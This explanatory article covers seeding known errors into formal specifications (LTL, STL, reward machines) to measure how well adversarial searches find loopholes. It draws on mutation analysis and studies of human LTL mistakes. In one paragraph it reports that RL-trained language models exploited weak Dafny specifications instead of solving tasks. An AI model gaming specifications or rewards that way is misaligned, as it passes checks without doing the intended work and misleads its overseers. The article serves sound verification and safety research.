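# Planting known errors in specifications to measure how many loopholes an automated search finds

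## What planting errors in a specification measures

A formal specification states, in a precise logical language, which behaviours of a program or an agent are acceptable. Software can check whether a behaviour meets the specification, but it cannot check whether the specification matches what the author wanted. When it doesn't match, a behaviour may satisfy every written requirement and still be wrong. Such a behaviour is a loophole, and an automated procedure that looks for loopholes, ideally before anyone trains or deploys the agent, is an adversarial search. To measure how good an adversarial search is, an experimenter plants known errors in copies of a trusted specification, runs the search on each copy, and counts how many of the resulting loopholes it finds.

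When a search finds no loopholes, the specification may be sound, or it may have loopholes that the search was too weak or too short to find. Software testers face the same problem. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) observe in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that a test suite is hardest to assess once it stops finding bugs, since the suite may be weak or the software may be mostly correct. A list of every fault in the program would resolve the uncertainty, but anyone who had that list would not need to test. Planting errors produces a short, artificial list of known faults that can be used to measure the search.

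### Specifications, loopholes and searches

A common language for describing how an agent should behave over time is linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas are true or false of a trace, meaning a sequence of states, and it adds a handful of operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if ... then" (→). Take a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse:

- G means "always". G ¬collision holds if the robot never collides with anything.
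- F means "eventually". F docked holds if the robot reaches its charging dock at some point.
- X means "next". X stopped holds if the robot is standing still one step from now.
- U means "until". closed U docked holds if the lid stays closed until the robot docks, and the robot does dock at some point.

Operators can be nested, as in G(request → F delivered), which means that whenever there is a request, a delivery eventually follows. Suppose the robot's author writes this formula for workers who call for parcels by pressing a button on a wall panel. The robot can satisfy the formula without delivering anything by parking in front of the panel so that nobody can reach the button. No request ever occurs, and an "if ... then" statement with a false first half counts as true. The author can close this loophole with a second requirement, G ¬blocking, which forbids the robot to block the panel.

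Training can lead a system to exploit loopholes even when nobody is looking for them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against an attached specification. Tan used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns reward, and rewarded successful verification. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Inspection showed that the models had been exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions, which Tan calls specification hacking. After Tan filtered out the vulnerable tasks, a revised training run raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

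An adversarial search deliberately looks for such behaviours. It can use reinforcement learning or another form of optimisation, a language model instructed to attack the specification, or a model checker. For example, *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to generate edge cases and other inputs likely to expose logical errors in specifications for Lean, a proof assistant. A model checker takes a state machine and a temporal formula, conceptually visits every reachable state and, if the formula fails, tries to produce a trace as a counterexample (Black, Ammann and Ding, *Model Checkers in Software Testing*, 2002).

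That kind of thoroughness helps only when somebody has written down the right formula to check. Outside an experiment, nobody has, so the search has to work from the author's intention, which exists as an idea or a paragraph of English.

### Error seeding and mutation analysis

Error seeding began as a way to counter overconfidence. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, from the early 1970s, Gerald Weinberg proposed a system that would insert random errors into a programmer's code, keep a hidden record of them, and measure how quickly the programmer found them. He took the idea from radar surveillance, where operators spend hours watching a screen for very rare events. Artificial aircraft on the screen kept the operators alert and showed how well they were performing. Weinberg called his version "bebugging" and conceded that artificial bugs are less realistic than artificial aircraft.

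Harlan Mills of IBM turned the practice of planting errors into a statistical estimate. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, credits him with the seeding idea and compares it to a wildlife census. Biologists catch some fish, tag and release them, and estimate the whole population from the share of tagged fish in a second catch. Seeding works the same way, except that the tagged errors are added to the program rather than caught in it. If testers find 73 of 100 planted bugs, to use the figures from Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, they have presumably found about 73% of the real bugs too. This assumes that planted and real bugs are equally easy to find. The 1977 report makes that assumption in its simplest model, but acknowledges that some errors seem to be found at once while others are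 hard for anyone to find.

Mutation analysis, by contrast, grades a set of tests. *Mutation 2000*, by Offutt and Untch, says that Richard Lipton proposed it in a class term paper in 1971, though the paper usually cited as its origin is *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The tester makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. These copies are called mutants, and the rules that generate them are called mutation operators. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's. Some mutants are equivalent, meaning that their output is always the same as the original's, so no test can kill them. The mutation score is therefore the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent ones.

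The case for treating such small faults as informative about the larger mistakes people make rests on two assumptions. The first is the competent programmer hypothesis, stated by Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, that a program by a competent author is either correct or close to a correct one. The second is the coupling effect, that tests that catch all the simple faults will also catch most of the complex ones.

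Budd and colleagues proved a coupling result for one narrow class of programs, decision tables, which map combinations of yes/no conditions to actions. For a table with n conditions and m rules, at most 2nm tests are enough to kill every mutant that differs in a single entry, even though there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. Those tests also distinguish the table from every non-equivalent table with the same conditions and actions. The proof requires each rule to trigger a distinct set of actions. Without that requirement the result can fail, and the paper gives two tables that behave differently on some input yet agree on a set of tests that kills all the mutants. Whether the coupling effect holds for ordinary programs is an empirical question, and Groce and colleagues judged the evidence for both assumptions "interesting but not completely compelling".

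Error seeding, as Cameron describes it, puts faults into the working code itself, at the risk that some of them stay there, whereas mutation analysis puts each fault in a separate copy. A test of loophole-finding takes the separate copies and the score from mutation analysis, and takes the inference from planted errors to unknown ones from error seeding.

Planted errors have already been used to grade fuzzers, which are programs that feed large numbers of generated inputs to other software to try to make it fail. When a fuzzer finds no crash in a real program, its user can't tell how much it has missed. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) reports that several popular fuzzers detected only a small percentage of mutants, which are copies of a program with small errors planted in them.

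### Three uses of mutation

Researchers have since carried mutation over from programs to specifications, and the word now covers three experiments that are easy to confuse.

One way to test a specification is to put a fault into the code and check whether the verifier still accepts the code as meeting the specification. If it does, the specification may be too weak to exclude that fault. Amaral and Mendes (2025) do this for Dafny programs in *MutDafny*. Model checking has a related technique called coverage, which *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) notes also perturbs the system.

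Another experiment, used in vacuity detection, is to change the specification but not the program, then check whether the program satisfies the changed specification. For the robot that blocks the panel, replacing F delivered in the original specification with "false" gives G(request → false). The robot satisfies that too, because no request ever occurs. The requirement to deliver therefore played no part in the robot's passing, so the pass was vacuous. The test checks one existing system against one specification and involves no search.

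To grade a search, the experimenter also changes the specification, but already knows that the changed version is faulty and tests whether the search finds the fault. The trusted reference specification, φ, stands for the author's intention during the experiment, and φ′ is a mutant of it. A loophole is a trace that the agent could produce in its environment and that satisfies φ′ but violates φ. Because the intention is now written as a formula, a computer can check whether a reported loophole is real, which is difficult when a search is used in practice. A mutant counts against the search if it has a reachable loophole that the search fails to find.

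Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, comes close to this design. The study took 12 programming tasks with specifications for Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, and deleted one postcondition (a requirement on the output) from each. Language models then had to write a program that the weakened specification accepts and that is nevertheless wrong. A program counted only if it passed four checks:

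- it verified against the weakened specification;
- it failed to verify once Agrawal restored the missing postcondition;
- it compiled and ran;
- it gave a wrong answer on at least one official test case.

Four models ran each task three times, for a total of 144 runs per search method. With three independent attempts per run, the models succeeded in 85 runs (59.0%). When they saw the verifier and test results from the previous attempt before each new one, they succeeded in 39 (27.1%).

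Agrawal's explanation is that corrective feedback leads a model to repair the mistake it should submit. In a control that supports this explanation, models that saw their earlier attempts but only dummy feedback succeeded in 71 runs. The experiment does not show what happens inside the models. Its results rest on 12 planted errors, regardless of the number of runs, and the gap did not reappear in the available tests with Dafny and Lean. Still, the planted errors made it possible to compare the two search methods. If the number of loopholes had been unknown, a low count from the feedback loop could have been mistaken for evidence that the specifications contained few.

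### The procedure from start to finish

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) offer a good model for counting planted errors, though from a neighbouring field. In *Measuring the Checker*, they graded the correctness checks that the KernelBench benchmark applies to GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Their rules generated 10,303 faulty kernels, but they scored the checks only on the 7,384 for which they had a witness, here a concrete, valid input on which the faulty kernel fails. A fault that no input can expose would lower every check's score alike and would not help to compare them.

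The official check missed 16.9% of the witnessed faults, but the rate varied widely by type, from 8.7% of arithmetic faults to 78.6% of faults in numerical precision. An experimenter who had planted only arithmetic faults would have overestimated how well the check catches faults in general.

The same bookkeeping carries over to loopholes. With the warehouse robot as the example, the experiment runs as follows.

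1. Fix a reference specification and an environment. The environment, typically a simulator or a state machine, determines which behaviours are possible. For the robot, the reference specification is G(request → F delivered) ∧ G ¬blocking, and the environment is a simulated warehouse.

2. Choose mutation operators and apply them to make mutants, each with one planted error. The operator "delete a conjunct" removes one of the requirements that "and" joins together. It can turn the robot's specification back into G(request → F delivered).

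3. Look for a witness for each mutant: a behaviour, possible in the environment, that satisfies the mutant and violates the reference specification. A trace in which the robot drives to the panel before anyone presses the button, and stays there, will do. Set aside the mutants that have no witness. Some are equivalent mutants, which accept exactly the same behaviours as the reference specification. Some forbid more than it does and allow nothing new. Others open a loophole on paper that the environment rules out, as it would if a railing kept the robot away from the panel.

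4. Run the search on every remaining mutant with the same budget of time or computation, and show it neither the reference specification nor the witness.

5. Check each behaviour that the search reports. It counts as a find if it is possible in the environment, satisfies the mutant and violates the reference specification. It need not match the witness, since one planted error can open many loopholes.

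6. Divide the number of mutants on which the search found a loophole by the number that have a witness. The result is the detection rate, the counterpart of the mutation score. A search that succeeds on 30 of 40 such mutants has a detection rate of 75%. Work out the rate for each mutation operator as well, because a search that finds every deleted conjunct may still miss most of the misplaced "until"s.

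## Choosing which errors to plant

As the KernelBench results showed, a detection rate holds only for the kinds of error that were planted. An experimenter can derive a list of errors from the grammar of the specification language, by collecting the small edits that turn one legal formula into another, or from records of the mistakes people make when they write specifications. The two methods can give quite different lists. For example, the most common human mistake in LTL is leaving out an "always", which the grammar-based operators described next cannot produce.

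### Errors from the grammar

*Mutation Operators for Specifications* (Black, Okun and Yesha, 2000) defines a set of mutation operators for temporal-logic specifications. It follows four principles from earlier work: each operator should model a fault that could occur in practice, each mutant should contain one simple change, every mutant should be syntactically correct, and users should be able to choose which operators to apply. Its examples are in CTL (computation tree logic), a relative of LTL that can also distinguish between possible futures, but the same edits work in LTL.

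Suppose the author of the warehouse robot's specification wants parcels to arrive undamaged, and writes

G(request → F(delivered ∧ intact)).

The main kinds of edit then give the following mutants, where ∨ means "or".

| Error | Mutant | A loophole it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator | G(request → F(delivered ∨ intact)) | The robot keeps the parcel safe and never hands it over |
| Missing condition | G(request → F delivered) | The robot delivers a crushed parcel |
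| Reversed implication | G(F(delivered ∧ intact) → request) | The robot never delivers anything |
| Negation | G(request → F(¬delivered ∧ intact)) | The robot holds on to the parcel |
| Wrong variable | G(request → F(docked ∧ intact)) | The robot takes the parcel to its charging dock |

The table includes the reversed implication because a study described below found that students often make that mistake. It is not in the set of operators that Black and colleagues defined, which changes → to ∧ or ∨ but never swaps the two sides. Other operators in their set replace a condition with "true" or "false", negate a longer expression, move parentheses, or exchange one comparison for another, such as < for ≤.

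Whether an edit loosens or tightens a formula depends on the polarity of the part it changes. Deleting "intact" permits robot behaviour that the original formula ruled out. Deleting "request" permits nothing new, because the resulting formula, G F(delivered ∧ intact), demands deliveries for ever, whether or not anyone asks for them. Tan, Sokolsky and Lee (2004), in *Specification-Based Testing with Linear Temporal Logic*, define mutation as replacing any part of a formula with a different formula. They call a part positive if it sits inside an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd. The left side of an implication counts as one negation, because a → b means ¬a ∨ b. If the edit changes the formula's meaning, making a positive part easier to satisfy loosens the formula and making a negative part easier to satisfy tightens it. To plant loopholes, an experimenter can therefore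 delete "and" conditions to the right of the arrow or add them to the left.

Black and colleagues used mutants to generate tests for programs, so their ranking of operators, with variable replacement first, does not carry over to loophole experiments. They gave each mutant to a model checker together with a correct state machine, and whenever the machine violated the mutant, the counterexample became a test. Their method needs mutants that forbid something the correct system does, whereas a loophole experiment needs mutants that allow something the reference specification forbids. For example, replacing x with "true" in "always (x ∨ y)" gives a formula that nothing can violate. This mutant yields no test, but it is the widest possible loophole.

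On a cruise-control specification, the mutation operators produced 879 mutants, and 405 of these (46%) replaced one variable or constant with another. The number of such mutants grows with the number of variables and constants multiplied by the number of places where they occur, while the other kinds grow only with the number of places. An experimenter who applies every mutation operator everywhere and pools the results therefore gets a score based nearly half on wrong variables or constants. None of the mutation operators removes or replaces a temporal operator such as G or U, so the score doesn't measure how well the search finds mistakes with those.

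### Errors that people make

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports four rounds of surveys, run over two years, to find the mistakes people make with LTL. In the first, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote and answered questions for one another, which gave the researchers a provisional list of misconceptions. They then tested the list on 57 students from the following year's course, 29 researchers who had seen LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

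In these last three rounds, people translating English sentences into LTL, as specification writers do, got 47%, 28% and 47% of them wrong. They did better at translating formulas into English, with error rates of 23%, 15% and 24%.

Two of the researchers developed a code book for classifying the wrong answers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 on a final sample, where 1 is perfect agreement. The wrong formulas received 180 tags, excluding missing parentheses, reasonable alternative readings of the English and answers that defied classification. An answer could receive more than one tag. The last column of the table follows from the logic of the example and does not apply to every error of that kind.

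| Error | Tags | Intended | Written | Does the example open a loophole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or added "always" | 64 | G(x → F y) | x → F y | Yes |
| Other under-constraint | 42 | ¬x U (x ∧ X G ¬x) | F(x ∧ X G ¬x) | Yes |
| Misused G, F or U | 25 | x U y | (G x) U y | No, it is stricter |
| Right condition, wrong moment | 17 | x U (y ∧ F z) | (x U y) ∧ F z | Yes, z may come before y |
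| Wrong connective or variable | 17 | G x | G y | Yes |
| Missing or added "eventually" | 13 | F x | x | No, it is stricter |
| Confusion about whether U guarantees its second part | 2 | x U y | (x U y) ∧ F y | No, the meaning is the same |

Leaving out "always" (G) greatly weakens a requirement. Without its G, the robot's delivery requirement becomes request → F delivered, which applies only to the first state. The robot has to serve anyone who is pressing the button when it starts up, but it can ignore everyone after that. In every round, at least one answer for each sentence lacked a G somewhere.

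The example of under-constraint in the table comes from a sentence about a red light that is on in exactly one state. Many people wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which means that at some point the light is on, and from the next state it stays off. They seem to have assumed that F picks out the first time the light comes on, but the formula also allows the light to come on any number of times earlier. Fifteen students and two formal-methods researchers made errors based on this assumption.

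People rarely swapped one temporal operator for another. When they misused one, they usually inserted an extra one, as in G(red) U ¬red, which can hold only if the light is off in the first state. Errors like that forbid too much, but the two largest categories mostly permit too much. Under-constraint does so by definition, and people writing formulas left out a G more often than they added one. These two categories account for 106 of the 180 tags, so the most common human errors are also good ones to plant in a loophole experiment.

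Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the work to LTLf, a version of LTL for traces that end. Their participants included 24 people recruited through a research symposium on finite-trace logics for AI, who got 34% of the formulas they wrote wrong. Students with little or no training in temporal logic got about two thirds wrong. The new data led the researchers to add six categories to the catalogue:

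- Implicit prefix: the formula describes the end of the trace correctly but leaves the beginning open, as with the flashing light. The earlier catalogue had filed this under "other under-constraint".
- Spreading X: the writer thinks that stacked X operators cover all the steps in between. For "red cannot stay on for three states in a row", some students wrote G ¬XXX red. This bans red from the fourth state onwards and yet lets it stay on for the first three.
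- Trace-split U: the writer expects the two sides of "until" to apply to separate stretches of the trace. F blue U F blue was meant to require at least two blue states, but one is enough.
- Cycle G: the writer expects G to skip some states. G(blue ∧ X ¬blue) was meant to make a light alternate, but no trace can satisfy it.
- Length, for finite traces only: the formula allows too few states or demands too many. An agent that can end its own episode could exploit a formula that accepts traces that are too short.
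- Last: the writer tries to describe the final state of an infinite trace, which has none.

Which errors are common also depends on who is writing. When the experts in the symposium group wrote formulas, the implicit prefix error received eight tags and a missing or added "always" only two. In each of two surveys of students on an embedded systems course, the "always" error received 23 tags. The expert numbers are small, and someone who made the same mistake in both logics counted twice, but they suggest that errors modelled on beginners' mistakes would be a poor match for specifications written by specialists.

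Gordon (2025), in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, proposes that many of these mistakes arise because English leaves a lot about time unsaid. "The door will open when you approach" can describe one occasion or a standing rule, and a writer who formalises it as one occasion omits the G. "And" often means "and then". One expert wrote ¬red U (red ∧ G ¬red) for the light that comes on once, which requires the light to be on and off at the same moment, since G includes the present. Gordon reanalysed the wrong formulas from the last two rounds of the 2022 study and found that such ambiguities could account for 12 of 15 expert mistakes and 12 of 25 student mistakes. Gordon did the classification alone, and simple slips could also explain the mistakes. Still, the result suggests planting errors where the English is ambiguous about time. For example, a missing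 G is a plausible mistake when the requirement contains no explicit "always".

Much larger data sets exist for students' homework. In *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs*, Killich, Vehlken and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of wrong and right formulas and had a language model propose rewrite rules to repair the wrong ones. They then checked by algorithm which pairs each rule explained. Such a repair rule is a mutation operator when applied in reverse.

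In propositional logic, which has no temporal operators, reversed implication was a frequent mistake. Given "Bob only goes if Celine does", students wrote that if Celine goes, Bob goes. Another 334 of 6,106 pairs (5.5%) had "or" where "and" belonged. The rules explained 84% of the propositional pairs but only 36% of 7,210 pairs in CTL. Either temporal mistakes are more varied, or this method is worse at finding the patterns in them. In both cases, a short list of rewrite rules is likely to miss many mistakes in temporal formulas.

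### Turning misconceptions into rewrite rules

A catalogue of human errors becomes a set of mutation operators once somebody writes each error as a rule that a program can apply. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, did this for the LTL Tutor, a free website that sets multiple-choice questions. The tutor generates a correct formula, applies the rules to it and offers the results as wrong answers. With α and β standing for any formulas, some of the rules are:

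- Missing "always": G α becomes α.
- Misused temporal operator: G α becomes F α, or α U β becomes (F α) U β.
- Exclusive "until": α U (¬α ∧ β) becomes α U β. The writer believes that α has to stop when β starts, and so sees no need to say it.
- Wrong moment: X(α ∧ β) becomes (X α) ∧ β.

The same group now calls this semantic mutation, and contrasts it with syntactic mutation in a 2026 talk, *Eventually, Understanding*. The talk uses the sentence "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". The correct formula is G(on U (¬on ∧ dest)), which requires the motor to turn off on arrival. Syntactic mutation edits the formula and yields mutants such as G(on U (¬on ∨ dest)) and G((¬on ∧ dest) U on). Semantic mutation has a rule for a missing "always", which yields on U (¬on ∧ dest), and a rule for exclusive "until", which yields G(on U dest).

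All four of these mutants open loopholes, but those in the two syntactic mutants are much easier to find. A robot that never starts its motor satisfies the first, and one that drives forever without arriving satisfies the second. A search that tries a few constant behaviours would find both. By contrast, G(on U dest) requires the robot to reach its destination but lets it leave the motor running once it is there. The mutant without the G covers only the first journey, so the robot has to complete one properly before it can switch off its motor halfway through the next. If this pattern is common, a set of syntactic mutants will overstate how well the search finds loopholes. A later section considers whether semantic mutants predict success on real errors any better.

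Some of the tutor's rules are no use for finding loopholes because they don't change a formula's meaning. The rule for people who doubt that "until" guarantees its second part turns α U β into the equivalent (α U β) ∧ F β. Another turns ¬α U α into F α, which is equivalent because anything that happens must happen for a first time. The tutor can easily discard equivalent formulas, since a program can decide whether two LTL formulas are equivalent.

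By April 2025, users of the tutor had answered 2,261 questions and got 530 wrong. Missing "always" accounted for 29% of the wrong answers, other under-constraint for 24% and misused temporal operators for 19%, the same order as in the 2022 study. These results support that order less strongly than independent data would, because the tutor draws the wrong answers it offers from the same catalogue and steers learners towards misconceptions they have already shown.

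Prasad and colleagues argue that learners would seldom choose syntactic mutants. If the English sentence means that whenever the engine is on, the headlight eventually comes on, learners are unlikely to pick G(engine ∧ F headlight), because nothing in the sentence suggests "and". This is plausible, but they do not measure how often learners pick each kind of mutant. The argument is also too broad, because their examples of unlikely errors include a reversed implication, which Killich and colleagues found to be common, at least in sentences with "only if".

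The closest measured comparison concerns programs. In *Conceptual Mutation Testing for Student Programming Misconceptions* (2024), Prasad, Greenman and colleagues went through thousands of examples in which students had misdescribed what a program should do. They grouped the examples by misunderstanding and turned the top-ranked groups into mutants. These took a few weeks to produce and outperformed mutants that experts had refined over several years. The result supports deriving errors from data instead of an expert's imagination. However, the study did not compare semantic with syntactic mutants of temporal formulas, and it used mutants to identify students' misconceptions, not to grade a search.

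### Thresholds, time bounds and rewards

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends temporal logic to measured quantities such as speed and puts time limits on the temporal operators. For example, F[0,60] delivered requires a delivery within 60 seconds. Black and colleagues defined a mutation operator for comparisons that applies directly to STL. It turns "water pressure < 100" into ≤ 100, > 100, = 100 or ≠ 100. They chose not to replace one number with another because that could produce too many mutants, but wrong numbers are an obvious error to plant in STL.

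It makes sense to plant wrong numbers that a tired engineer might type. An author who confuses units could write speed < 7.2 instead of speed < 2, since two metres per second is 7.2 kilometres per hour. An extra zero turns F[0,60] into F[0,600]. Extending the time limit loosens F but tightens G, which then has to hold for longer. Swapping < for ≤ matters only when the quantity equals the limit, so for a continuous measurement it will rarely open a loophole worth counting.

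A reward machine specifies a task as a set of states and the transitions between them. Events trigger the transitions, some of which give a reward. A loophole in a reward machine is a way to collect reward without doing the task. In a machine for the warehouse robot, picking up a parcel leads from "empty" to "carrying", putting it down leads back, and delivering it also leads back but gives one point. If the planted error moves the point to the pick-up, the robot can collect reward forever by lifting and dropping the same parcel. Other candidates are a transition to the wrong state and a missing condition on a transition. The studies of human error above cover neither STL nor reward machines, so choosing errors in these formalisms is currently a matter of judgement.

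### One error or several, and how many of each

Each copy should contain one error. If a copy contains two and the search finds a loophole created by one, the experimenter doesn't learn whether the search can find the other, and an easy loophole can hide a hard one every time. Errors can also interfere with each other. The mistaken formula ¬red U (red ∧ G ¬red) accepts no trace, so if it is joined to other requirements by "and", no error in those requirements can open a loophole.

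"One error" should mean one mistake, however many symbols it changes, because a single misunderstanding can alter a specification in several places. The size of the edit is also a poor guide to the size of the loophole. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) derives mutants of programs from altered descriptions of what the program should do. By one measure of textual distance, these mutants are more than 20 times as far from the original code as those of μBERT, another mutation tool. Yet among the mutants that tests killed, the two kinds differed from the original in behaviour by similar amounts (0.46 and 0.40 on average).

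People sometimes make several mistakes in one formula, and Greenman and colleagues often had to attach more than one tag to an answer. To cover this case, an experimenter can add a smaller set of copies with two errors each and report its detection rate separately.

The human catalogue is the natural starting point for the mix, but it has gaps that grammar-based operators can fill. The survey questions involved three coloured lights, or a locomotive with three features, so there was little chance of picking the wrong variable. A real specification may have dozens of variables with similar names, so wrong variables should be planted more often than their share of the tags suggests. A reasonable selection would be missing "always", unconstrained beginnings, conditions at the wrong moment, exclusive "until", missing conditions, reversed implications, wrong variables and, where the language has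 them, wrong thresholds or time limits.

If a language model writes the specifications, the planted errors should imitate that model's own mistakes. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may have absorbed human misconceptions, but the experimenter can observe the model's mistakes directly by having it translate requirements for which the correct formula is known.

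It is better to plant roughly equal numbers of each kind of error than to match their real frequencies. A set of 180 mutants with the 2022 study's proportions would have 64 with an "always" error and only 13 with an "eventually" error, too few for a useful detection rate. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (Brancas, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) samples its mutation operators in proportion to students' errors, which suits its purpose of building realistic sets of bugs. An experimenter measuring a detection rate can weight the results by real frequency afterwards.

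A sensible minimum is about 30 mutants of each kind, not counting those without a witness. If the search finds half of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, compared with about 31 points if there were only 10. With eight kinds, that makes 240 mutants, but the experimenter has to generate many more because some will duplicate others and some will open no loophole.

One reference specification will seldom have room for 30 errors. The robot's original specification, G(request → F delivered) ∧ G ¬blocking, has only two places to drop a G. Reaching 30 takes a collection of specifications, preferably written by different people, since thirty variations on one formula would mostly test the search against the same loophole. If a specification has more places than needed, the experimenter should pick among them at random. The experimenter should also settle the whole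 list before running the search, so that early results cannot influence which errors are planted.

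## Checking that each planted error opens a loophole

Many of the errors on such a list will open no loophole. Fellner, Tabaei Befrouei and Weissenbacher (2019), in *Mutation Testing with Hyperproperties*, planted small faults in models of hardware and other systems, then used a model checker to look for a test that exposes each fault. On average it found one for about 60% of them. If specifications behave similarly, a search that finds every loophole will score only about 60% when the experimenter divides by the total number of planted errors. A search that scores 45% will look poor, although it has found three quarters of the loopholes. Before running the search, the experimenter therefore has to work out which planted errors open a loophole, first by comparing the formulas and then by checking what the environment allows.

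### Comparing the mutant with the reference

Take a delivery robot with three requirements:

φ = F g ∧ G(d → b) ∧ G ¬s

The symbol g means that the parcel has arrived, d that the robot is in a secured doorway, b that its badge has authorisation, and s that the parcel is damaged. The robot must eventually deliver the parcel, never be in a secured doorway without authorisation, and never damage the parcel.

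A loophole in a mutant φ′ is a trace that satisfies φ′ ∧ ¬φ. Swapping the roles gives φ ∧ ¬φ′, which describes the traces that the author wanted to allow and the mutant forbids. There are four cases, depending on which of these two formulas any trace can satisfy:

- Equivalent: no trace satisfies either, so the mutant and the reference accept the same traces.
- Strictly stronger: only φ ∧ ¬φ′ has a trace. The mutant forbids more than the reference and allows nothing new.
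- Strictly weaker: only φ′ ∧ ¬φ has a trace. The mutant allows everything the reference does, and something else as well.
- Incomparable: both have traces. The mutant allows something unwanted and also forbids something harmless.

*A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (2018) expresses the same distinction using implication. A formula is weaker than any formula that implies it, and two formulas are incomparable if neither implies the other. Only weaker and incomparable mutants can open a loophole. Each row of the table shows one change to the robot's specification.

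| Change | New clause | Relation to φ | A loophole it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete G ¬s | (none) | Weaker | The robot delivers a crushed parcel |
| Reverse the implication | G(b → d) | Incomparable | The robot never gets authorisation and uses the door anyway |
| Drop the G from the door clause | d → b | Weaker | The robot starts elsewhere and later uses the door without authorisation |
| Replace F g with G g | G g | Stronger | None |
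| Replace F g with ¬g U g | ¬g U g | Equivalent | None |

The reversed clause, G(b → d), requires the robot to be in the doorway whenever its badge has authorisation. It therefore forbids the harmless act of carrying an authorised badge down a corridor, and places no limit on a robot without authorisation. Dropping the G, as with the warehouse robot, leaves a check on only the first step. G g requires g, that the parcel has arrived, to hold at every step, including the first, so a robot that still has a delivery to make cannot satisfy it. ¬g U g is the harmless rewrite of "eventually" from the LTL Tutor's rules.

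Some mistakes weaken a formula so far that it accepts everything. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) asked people to formalise the requirement that at some time in the first 30 seconds a vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One respondent with a background in formal logic wrote F[0,30](speed > 100 → G[0,20] speed > 100). This formula holds if the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, because the "if" part is false at that moment and the implication is therefore true. It also holds if the speed is above 100 throughout the first 30 seconds, because the implication is then true at the start.

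Software can sort LTL mutants into the four cases. In *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (2026), Duret-Lutz shows how the free library Spot checks whether one formula implies another. To check a mutant, the method translates φ′ and ¬φ into automata, which are state machines that accept exactly the traces satisfying a formula. It then combines the two into a product that accepts only the traces both accept, and looks for an accepting run. The trace of any such run is a loophole on paper.

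One example compares G(p → F q) with G p → F q, which is the warehouse robot's delivery rule with the parentheses in the wrong place. Spot returns a trace with no request at the first step, a request at the second, and no delivery after that. The misparenthesised formula accepts this trace because it requires a delivery only if there is a request at every step. The trace is infinite, but a computer can store it because it ends in a cycle that repeats forever.

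Testers of ordinary programs have no such method, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. *Mutation Analysis* (Gopinath, Görz and Groce, 2022) reports that 10% to 40% of program mutants could be equivalent, with a later estimate of 23%. Researchers are still working on better ways to guess which mutants are equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) found that language models did better than ten established techniques.

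Formulas with thresholds need more care because, as Dokhanchi and colleagues note, a solver may treat "speed > 100" and "speed > 80" as unrelated true/false variables, even though the first implies the second. Suppose the reference is G(speed < 2) and a planted error tightens it to G(speed < 1). The mutant is stronger, so it opens no loophole, but a solver that treats the two limits as unrelated will report one in which the robot's speed is both below 1 and at least 2 metres per second. Dokhanchi and colleagues fix this by replacing overlapping conditions with ranges that do not overlap.

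Reading a few of the traces that satisfy φ′ ∧ ¬φ is also useful. Prasad and colleagues have a tool that samples traces on which two candidate formulas disagree and asks a person which ones are acceptable, and an experimenter can do the same here. If nobody would object to the traces, the reference specification is too strict, and finding one reveals little about the search.

### Checking what the environment allows

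Suppose the simulator keeps the door locked unless the robot's badge has authorisation, and the robot can never be in the doorway without authorisation. Then neither door error opens a loophole. Their mutants still require an intact parcel to arrive, so the robot can satisfy them and violate φ only by being in the doorway without authorisation. Of the five mutants in the table, only the one without G ¬s still has a loophole.

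Judging this by eye is risky. If authorisation lasts only ten seconds, the robot can open the door properly and wait in the doorway until the authorisation expires. The mutant with the dropped G then has a reachable loophole after all. The mutant with the reversed implication still has none, because the robot needs authorisation before it enters the doorway, and G(b → d) forbids it from having authorisation before then.

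To compute the answer, the experimenter describes the environment as a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state after each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The procedure for one mutant is:

1. Test whether any trace satisfies φ′ ∧ ¬φ. If none does, set the mutant aside.
2. Translate φ′ ∧ ¬φ into an automaton.
3. Build the product of the environment and the automaton. Each of its states records both the situation in the environment and the automaton's progress through the formula.
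4. Find the accepting end components by graph search. These are groups of product states in which the robot can stay forever while meeting the automaton's condition for acceptance.
5. Compute the highest probability with which any policy can reach one of them. As *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) explains, this equals the highest probability of satisfying the formula.
6. If the probability is above zero, save the policy that achieves it and a trace that it produces. They are the witness.

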